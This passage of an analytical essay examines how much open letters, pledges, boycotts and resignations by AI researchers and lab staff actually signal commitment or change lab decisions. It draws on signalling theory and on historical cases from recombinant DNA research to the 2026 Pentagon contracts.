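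Labs also have a commercial reason to prefer agents. In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that only gives advice, and that agents will learn faster because they can choose what to try next. The labs have mostly behaved as he expected. Scientist AI might appeal to them as a safeguard for their agents, but they would still be building agents.

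In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million, some of it from the Future of Life Institute. No leading lab has announced that it will give up agents for such a system.

### Could engineers refuse to build them?

The statements did not slow the building of autonomous agents, but a norm among researchers of refusing to build them might. Few people know how to train a leading model to act over long periods, and labs compete hard for them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. One engineer who refuses achieves little, because a colleague takes over the work. If the colleagues also refuse, the lab has to find replacements among the few people qualified, some of whom may hold the same view, and it could lose months.

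Researchers' leverage over the labs is limited. Ordinary programmers can write the loop that turns a model into an agent, as Auto-GPT showed, so a refusal to work on agents would mainly affect the training of models. Labs are also coming to depend less on their staff, since agents already do much of OpenAI's research work. If agents can take over the training too, a strike by the people who do it now would matter much less.

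Engineers would also have to agree on what they were refusing to build. Many of them use coding agents every day and would not want to give them up. They might refuse to build agents that can spend money, copy themselves or run for days without anyone checking on them, but they would have to define each of these in a way that still made sense a year later.

No group of AI researchers appears to have pledged to stop building autonomous agents. Even the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 did not promise to stop working on automated AI research.

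### What became of the 2018 weapons pledge

The nearest precedent is the pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which Google DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed. It was easier to write than a pledge on agents would be, because the signers were rejecting one recognisable thing, a weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention. It also required little of DeepMind, which had no weapons business to give up.

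Google had made a broader promise a month earlier, when it published AI principles after a staff protest over a military contract. The principles listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons in general. Google removed that list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. They cited global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and said companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

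Removing the list did not break the pledge. The pledge allows a company to supply AI for a weapon that a person aims and fires, and there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind is building one that kills by itself. But the signers also promised not to "support" autonomous weapons. A company that sells general-purpose models to armed forces may not know everything those forces do with the models, and the pledge does not make anyone responsible for finding out.

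A lab can keep to a limit on autonomous weapons without having signed anything in 2018. Anthropic did not exist then, but in February 2026 it refused a demand from the U.S. Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. It said the models weren't reliable enough, and it risked its government contracts by refusing. The restriction came from the company's own terms of use. Max Tegmark responded that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write such limits into law.

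The 2018 signatories had also asked governments for such laws. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

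## Why does signing cost so little, and what does a signature show?

A signature on one of the three statements is fairly good evidence that the signer was worried about AI, but very weak evidence that they would give anything up to slow it down. A professor who wanted to stop every large training run and a chief executive about to start one could both sign the extinction statement without lying.

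### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message. In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the two want slightly different decisions. Suppose a scientist knows how dangerous a new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every level is equally likely. A minister wants the level of caution to match the danger, but the scientist wants it to be 0.1 higher.

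If the minister believed whatever number she heard, the scientist would add 0.1 to the truth. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact numbers. But he can still credibly tell her whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and she will respond with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, he would like her to choose 0.4, halfway between her two responses, so he has no preference between the two messages. If the danger is lower he prefers the lower response, and if it is higher he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted 0.25 or more of extra caution, though, she could learn nothing from what he said.

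Cheap talk can therefore be worth listening to when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. An open letter is a crude form of cheap talk, since readers learn only whether somebody signed. Readers also had less reason to trust the executives who signed the extinction statement than the minister has to trust her scientist. Executives would gain from looking responsible whether they planned to slow down or speed up.

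Michael Spence described a more reliable kind of message in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how long she studied. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so she doesn't study, while a more productive worker does because she spends only 0.75 for the same gain. Employers can then tell them apart, even if studying teaches them nothing useful.

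Education works as a signal in this model because it costs one group more than it's worth to them. If it cost everyone less than it's worth to them, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing from it. Signing a letter costs researchers almost nothing, whether they are committed or indifferent. Resigning costs both kinds of researcher a salary, but one who thinks the work is dangerous at least gets to stop doing it.

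### What one signature is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers would give up something real for a slowdown, such as pay or a promotion. If all 1,000 are asked to sign a letter, 95% of these committed researchers sign, but so do 70% of the others, because they share the worry and signing takes a minute. The letter then has 190 committed signers and 560 others. Picking at random from the signers, rather than from all 1,000 researchers, raises the chance of finding a committed one only from 20% to about 25%.

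Now suppose 20% of the committed researchers resign over the issue, and 1% of the rest do too. Then 40 committed researchers and 8 others resign, so a researcher who resigns is about 83% likely to be committed.

| What the researcher does | Committed (of 200) | Others (of 800) | Chance that he or she is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| Declines to sign | 10 | 240 | 4% |
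| Resigns | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| Stays | 160 | 792 | 17% |

Signing or resigning is evidence of commitment to the extent that committed researchers are more likely to do it than others. They are about 1.4 times as likely to sign and 20 times as likely to resign, so resigning is much stronger evidence. Staying in the job is weak evidence of indifference, since most committed researchers stay too.

A reader learns more from a researcher's refusal to sign than from a signature, because nearly all the committed researchers sign. But a list of signatures doesn't distinguish people who read the letter and refused from the many who never saw it.

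### What early signers of the pause letter believed

Nobody has measured the real percentages. The best evidence about what signers had in mind comes from a student project by Struckman and Kupiec. They emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter with public addresses and nearly every early signer at MIT, then interviewed 21 early signers and received written answers from others.

The students wrote the paper for a course and admit to "unabashed sampling bias". About three quarters of the people they contacted did not take part. They included the MIT signers partly because an email from an MIT address was more likely to reach them. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, after a month of public criticism, when some signers may have wanted to distance themselves from the letter. The sample is also weak evidence about the thousands who later signed on the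 website, because it was drawn from the earliest signers, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had sought out personally.

Even so, some of the signers who answered disagreed with what they had signed, and one hadn't read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected a pause. He also said he didn't want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", although he had just signed a request that it stop training larger models. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the other names gave the letter a chance of being noticed.

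James Koppel, a programmer and researcher, was at the other extreme. He thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason enough not to try. The list of signatures doesn't show how his views differed from Vardi's.

The signers the students heard from all thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. But most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Vardi was more concerned with "the clear and present danger". Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people weigh up a document like this and sign if they agree with it on average.

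That is a sensible way to decide whether to sign, particularly when no better letter is available. But it means that a large number of signatures is poor evidence of support for any particular demand in the letter.

### Why the price stays low

Signers give up little, mainly because they promise nothing. Most people who signed the pause letter would have lost nothing if the labs had agreed to stop. The executives who signed the extinction statement had something to give up, but the statement didn't require them to. In a September 2026 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, an actor playing Dario Amodei said, "I urge you to urge me to stop." Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that the line later appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters.

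Organisers also have a reason to ask little of signatories, because they want more names. Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 that a long menu of remedies would have diluted the extinction statement's message. Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that the drafters of the superintelligence statement had added its conditions to win over doubters. When organisers soften or leave out a demand, people who would have objected to it can sign, including people who would never have given anything up for it.

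Suppose the letter in the invented example had been stricter, asking the 1,000 researchers to promise not to work on any larger model, and that 30% of the committed researchers and 2% of the rest had signed. A reader could then be 79% sure that any given signer was committed. But the organisers would have 76 names instead of 750, and newspapers tend to report the number of names.

A long list also protects the people on it, because a lab can easily fire one critic but can hardly fire a thousand. Some employees want more protection than that, and about a quarter of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 did so anonymously. People who fear their employer therefore have a good reason to sign a mass letter rather than speak alone. But the thousandth person to sign takes much less risk than the first, so the thousandth name is weaker evidence of commitment.

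Signing the same statement is also riskier for some people than for others. The fifteen employees of leading American labs who signed the superintelligence statement did so with few of their colleagues, so their signatures are better evidence of commitment than those of professors with permanent jobs.

### Does signing replace doing more?

Easy signing could do harm if people then felt they had done their part. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested a version of this worry in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). In one experiment at a university, they used poppies, which Canadians wear to honour war veterans. Some people wore one visibly, others took one away in an envelope, and a third group received none. Someone further along then asked all of them to donate to veterans. The people with a hidden poppy gave the most, while those wearing one gave little more than those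 who received none.

The researchers think a public token of support satisfies people's wish to look good, so they have less reason to do more, while a private one makes them think about their own values and act on them. How strongly people already felt about the cause also affected the result. An open letter is a very public token, so the finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that signing will lead to further action. But it doesn't show that public support makes people do less than they would have done without it.

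Other experiments, though not direct repeats of this one, have had mixed results. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards. Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein (2015), in *Substitute or Stepping Stone?*, found that small online actions made people less willing to take part offline. Psychologists have also studied the broader worry that people who do one good thing feel free to skip the next, which they call moral licensing. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019), in their review *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, found that the effect was small or absent after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

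These experiments measured small donations and willingness to give some time, whereas an AI researcher's next step might be to give up a career. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023 and launched the non-profit LawZero two years later, so signing evidently didn't satisfy him. But one person's example can't settle the question, and he was unusually committed to begin with.

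### What a cheap signature can still do

Readers of a list of names also learn about one another, which can matter even if each signature is weak evidence by itself. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explains why people need common knowledge when each will act only if others do. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

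Three engineers at a lab, Anna, Ben and Carla, might all think a launch is dangerous, but each is willing to object only if the other two do. If a friend tells each of them in confidence that the other two are worried, each knows that all three are worried, but Anna doesn't know that Ben has been told. As far as she knows, Ben thinks he is alone and will stay silent, so she stays silent too. If all three see their names together on a public letter, Anna knows that Ben knows he isn't alone.

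The Center for AI Safety said in the preamble to its extinction statement that one aim was to create common knowledge. Making it easy to sign helps with this, because the organisers want everybody who shares the worry to sign, including people who would do nothing more.

But Anna needs to know that Ben will object, and she can learn from his signature only that he is worried. If 75 of a lab's 100 senior researchers sign a letter, then by the invented percentages about 19 of them would give something up, and nobody knows which 19. That isn't enough for a refusal to work that needs 50 people. Staff can solve this problem by writing down what they will do if the company doesn't change course, as OpenAI's employees did when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

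### A statement that named one company

Unlike the three statements, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses a company by name. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

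*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) names the Center for AI Safety as the statement's organiser, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. However, the center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the center as having joined "a rare coalition".

The charge is partly fair, since Anthropic did give up its promise to pause and does tell investors that AI is speeding up its research. But the signers are wrong to say that it weakened its pledges "quietly". Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, and the man who led the rewrite debated it with critics in public.

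The site listed about ninety names at first. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) gives a total of around 430 by the following evening. The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Constantin notes that the signers rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, is listed next to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

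An accusation is harder to attribute to any one interest when people with opposed interests make it, though they may mean different things by it. Verdon presumably doesn't want Anthropic to slow down. Several signers also have commercial reasons to criticise the company. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. Naming a company can make signing attractive to its rivals and risky for people who depend on it.

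The people with most to lose by signing are probably those who work on AI safety. Huamani reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, although nothing binds them to do so, and that the company matches shares that employees pledge. Amodei was worth $22.7 billion after the first day of trading. If that is nearly all Anthropic stock, his pledge would come to about $18 billion. Some of the founders' money is likely to go to AI safety research, so a small non-profit that hopes to receive it, unlike a Harvard psychologist, has a good reason not to call the company unsafe.

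None of the people first listed on the site gave a leading lab as their current employer. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent scientists behind the extinction statement, were not on that list. They may have objected to singling out one company, or perhaps nobody had asked them.

The organisers may also have softened the text. In its announcement on the same day, the Future of Life Institute quoted a version with a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence". The version on the website contains only a call to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power. Neither organisation explained the difference, so it isn't clear which wording came first or why it changed.

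The share sale went ahead the next day, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that this beat the record SpaceX had set in June. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that they closed 17% higher.

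That is a poor test of the statement, however. Companies normally take orders for shares for weeks and settle the price just before trading begins, so the signers were too late to affect much. Since October, investors had also been able to read the company's own warning of existential risk.

Amodei gave an answer of sorts at the opening bell, whether or not he had the statement in mind. He said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This, too, commits Anthropic to little, because he named no level of danger at which it would stop and no way for outsiders to check that it had slowed down. In an interview with CNBC that day, he compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He suggested that Anthropic might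 drive at 90, which is still 50% faster than the old speed.

### Leaving, and being made to leave

Jacob Coxon made a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, ten weeks before the share sale. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* describes him as a 27-year-old who had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and he accused them of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) adds his explanation that Anthropic raced to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

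Coxon left the AI industry altogether, which makes his resignation better evidence of commitment. A researcher who moves to a rival lab may just want more money. Coxon gave up a career in one of the best-paid fields, and presumably any Anthropic shares he hadn't yet earned.

Anthropic quickly replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The next day, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said publicly that he shared much of Coxon's concern. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* explains that Hubinger was thinking of a longer period than Coxon, and of future systems that improve themselves. Amodei then published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which Huamani describes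 as a response to Coxon. Even David Sacks, an investor close to Donald Trump who had long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears, said that the share sale "must be paused" until somebody had investigated the claims.

It's harder to show that Coxon slowed anything down. The sale was not paused. Fortune reported that OpenAI, the other company he had accused, told reporters on the day he resigned that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. A personal sacrifice is better evidence of what someone believes than a signature on a letter, but a company can respond to either with only a statement.

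Public resignations may also become weaker evidence of commitment as they become more common. State of AI already calls them "a recognized genre", with a social media thread and a warning. Someone who was already tired of the job could resign publicly and gain an audience, or perhaps an offer from a non-profit. If that raised the share of uncommitted researchers who resign from 1% to 5% in the invented example, 40 uncommitted researchers would resign along with the 40 committed ones. The chance that a person who resigned was committed would fall from 83% to 50%.

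On 8 October, a month after Coxon left, Bengio urged other safety-minded staff to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). As with the open letters, other people would make the sacrifice, since Bengio works outside the leading labs and has no job at one to give up. The people who left would also lose their influence inside the companies. If half of the 200 committed researchers in the example resigned, along with 1% of the others, the committed would make up only 11% of those who remained. The committed researchers who stayed would have fewer allies the next time a lab proposed a risky launch. Leaving would do more good than staying only if the lab found those who left hard to replace, or if the public took more notice of them outside.

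The next day, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

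Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Either way, the dismissals aren't a signal of the kind Spence described, because the three didn't choose to lose their jobs. But they could change how risky it seems to colleagues to speak up. Staff who believe OpenAI have no new reason to fear signing a letter, but if staff believe the researchers, fewer of them will sign anything critical, and the signatures that remain will be stronger evidence of commitment. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who shares that fear has good reason to wait until several hundred colleagues will sign too.

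## Which letters by scientists or staff did change decisions, and why?

Scientists and staff have sometimes got what they asked for in a letter. Biologists halted risky experiments in 1974 and 2012, a Korean university ruled out autonomous weapons in 2018, and OpenAI's board gave in to its employees in 2023. In the clearest of these cases, the signers either stopped their own work or could quit together. Two letters from 2026 failed when the U.S. military wanted the opposite of what the signers asked for.

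### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. To copy it, they put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used the method to make *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. Some of their colleagues worried that bacteria carrying new resistance genes, or genes from tumour viruses, might spread to people.

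On 26 July 1974, eleven biologists led by Paul Berg published a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They advised only caution for a wider set of experiments with animal DNA.

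The scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA pledged to put off certain experiments and asked others to do the same. Cohen and Boyer, the people best able to do those experiments, were among the signers. The signers accepted that some worthwhile research would have to wait and that some might never happen.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules, which the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for riskier work. The most dangerous experiments needed airlocks and showers on exit,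 and some had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The letter caused the signers' own pause, since they carried it out themselves. It's less obvious why their competitors went along. One likely reason is that NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its support. Another is that academic scientists gain little from an experiment they can't publish, and publishing would have revealed that they had broken the moratorium. An AI lab, by contrast, can sell a model without telling anyone when it trained it. The signers had also planned how the pause would end, by calling for an international meeting early the next year and an NIH committee to write guidelines. Altman's objection to the pause letter, that nobody knew what would happen after six months, would not have applied to their letter.

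The 2012 pause on bird flu research began under more pressure. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. In December 2011 the U.S. government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers.

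On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers promised to stop for 60 days any work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier said the organisers were worried the government might stop the research. NIH, which had funded Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies, announced that it would observe the pause too. The researchers kept their promise, but the government might well have forced them to stop anyway, so their letter may have influenced the terms of the pause more than whether there was one.

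Michael Osterholm, a member of the government's biosecurity board, rightly thought 60 days was too short to agree on rules, and the researchers extended the pause. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the pause had served its purpose. They pointed out that experts had reviewed the safety of the work and that Dutch advisers still considered the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory appropriate. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, after NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of its rules for funding such work (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

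In 2014, after U.S. government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks. A rival group, which included the leaders of both H5N1 studies, replied that the work was safe and essential. On 17 October, the government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind. The Cambridge group got much of what it wanted, but Epstein describes the funding pause as a response to the accidents. The accidents would probably have led to the pause even without the group's statement.

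### KAIST and Project Maven

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. A group of AI researchers organised by Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, asked the university's president for an assurance that the centre would not, and did not get one. On 4 April more than fifty of them, from 30 countries, announced a boycott. The signatories, who included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, pledged not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until they had the assurance (letter reproduced in Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

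KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president said the university did not intend to develop "killer robots". Crowder (2018) quotes Walsh as saying that this left "some questions unanswered". The president then promised that KAIST would do no research on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and on 9 April the signers called off the boycott.

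The researchers had asked for the assurance privately and got it only after they published their letter, so the boycott almost certainly produced it. But it is doubtful that the boycott changed any research. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST denied having any plan to work on such weapons. If that is true, KAIST gave up nothing, and it did not offer to close the centre or end its work with Hanwha. The boycott would have hurt KAIST more than most signers, who could easily avoid one university, because KAIST stood to lose contact with many of the best-known people in the field at once.

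Google's staff won a larger concession that spring. In September 2017 the company had signed a contract to provide AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and to stay out of "the business of war", and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018, roughly two months after the letter became public, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019 (Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018)).

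There is good evidence that the protest caused Google's decision on Maven. Greene, who made the decision, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, 2018). That comes close to saying she acted because of the protest, and no other cause explains the decision as well. But the letter was only part of the protest, and the resignations and bad publicity may have mattered more. The staff also got less than they had asked for, since Google worked on Maven for another nine months and Greene's division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon contract, worth billions of dollars.

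### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter said that staff might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised on Sunday to hire any of them who wanted to come. The directors held out on Monday, prepared to see whether the employees would carry out their threat, but agreed to bring Altman back about two days after the letter appeared.

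The staff wrote only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who didn't sign, later said that people had felt pressured to sign, so some of the 747 would probably have stayed. But if even half of them had left, the directors would have had no functioning company to govern.

A threat to resign works better when it is easy to carry out, and Microsoft had made it very easy for OpenAI's staff to leave by offering them jobs. Salesforce's chief executive also offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI employee. Fortune (2023) credits the threatened exodus, together with Microsoft's offer, with ending the crisis. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and some were considering legal action. They might have succeeded on their own, though probably not within two days.

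Three of the four directors lost their seats, including Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman and then signed the letter against his own board. Fortune describes two of their replacements as more investor-friendly. The most effective letter ever signed inside an AI lab was not about slowing development. The employees, the investors and Microsoft all wanted OpenAI to carry on much as before. If the same 747 people had demanded an end to a training run, Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them jobs.

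### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board still controlled the business in 2024, when the company proposed turning it into an independent for-profit company. On 23 April 2025, a group of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees published an open letter against the plan. Fortune reported that the signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Hugging Face's Margaret Mitchell. The signers had very little to withhold from OpenAI, since none of them could stop its work and the former employees had already left.

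*Not for Private Gain* (2025) was addressed to two officials with power over OpenAI, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They can enforce a nonprofit's duty to its charitable purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signers asked them to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control. They argued that a for-profit board would have to consider shareholders' interests, and that the attorneys general would lose most of their authority over the company.

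Twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders", whom it didn't name, and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI (2025)). Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than six months before the letter, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused the decision. Her office retained lawyers and a financial adviser, and it says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Fortune (2025) lists other pressures, including a lawsuit by Elon Musk. The letter may have strengthened the officials' position by showing them that experts would support firm demands. But the signers needed the officials to act, and the officials could have forced the change without the letter.

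OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' profits, which the signers had wanted to keep. But under the final agreement, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. None of the three main AI statements led to a change in who inside a lab can stop a launch.

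### Two letters that failed in 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. By 27 February, more than 200 employees of those two companies had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Signers wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing those uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Within a couple of weeks, nearly a thousand people had signed (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

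OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon before the end of February, at most a day after Axios reported on the letter. The military may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI set some technical limits. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own checks on how the military uses them.

Employees objected, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a deal that he said had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI published new contract language, which had not yet been formally signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). It forbids domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, and requires a separate agreement before the National Security Agency can use the models (Notebookcheck). The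 signers therefore got part of what they wanted on surveillance within days. Their letter and the customer boycott both contributed to the backlash, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the dispute (Fortune, 2026).

Google held out for two more months. In late April more than 600 of its employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared secrecy would keep them from learning how the military used their models (Quartz (2026)). Google signed anyway, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

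Google's terms appear weaker than OpenAI's. The contract says that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But experts consulted by Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, said that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, read the terms as obliging Google to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. (OpenAI has published less of its contract, so the comparison is uncertain.)

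Some employees also tried to persuade managers directly. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and then wrote to the chief executive. He says senior managers had insisted Google would not give in. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), but the Pentagon contract remained in place.

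Google gave way to its staff over Maven in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over the project, said employees now have less influence because layoffs have weakened them and companies think AI may replace some engineers. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which makes protests harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the deal or the letter.

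The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered more. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google could drop Maven in 2018 and lose one contract, but by 2026 it had seen that a company that refused could lose much of its other business too, and its main competitors had already agreed. Neither group of employees appears to have threatened to leave together, a threat that might have made refusing look less damaging than agreeing.

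### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some letters worked: the signers control the work or can leave together, they ask for one specific thing, a single person or board can grant it, the decision is due soon, and an outside power is ready to act. In the table, "outside power" means anyone who can reward or punish the decision-maker, including a company.

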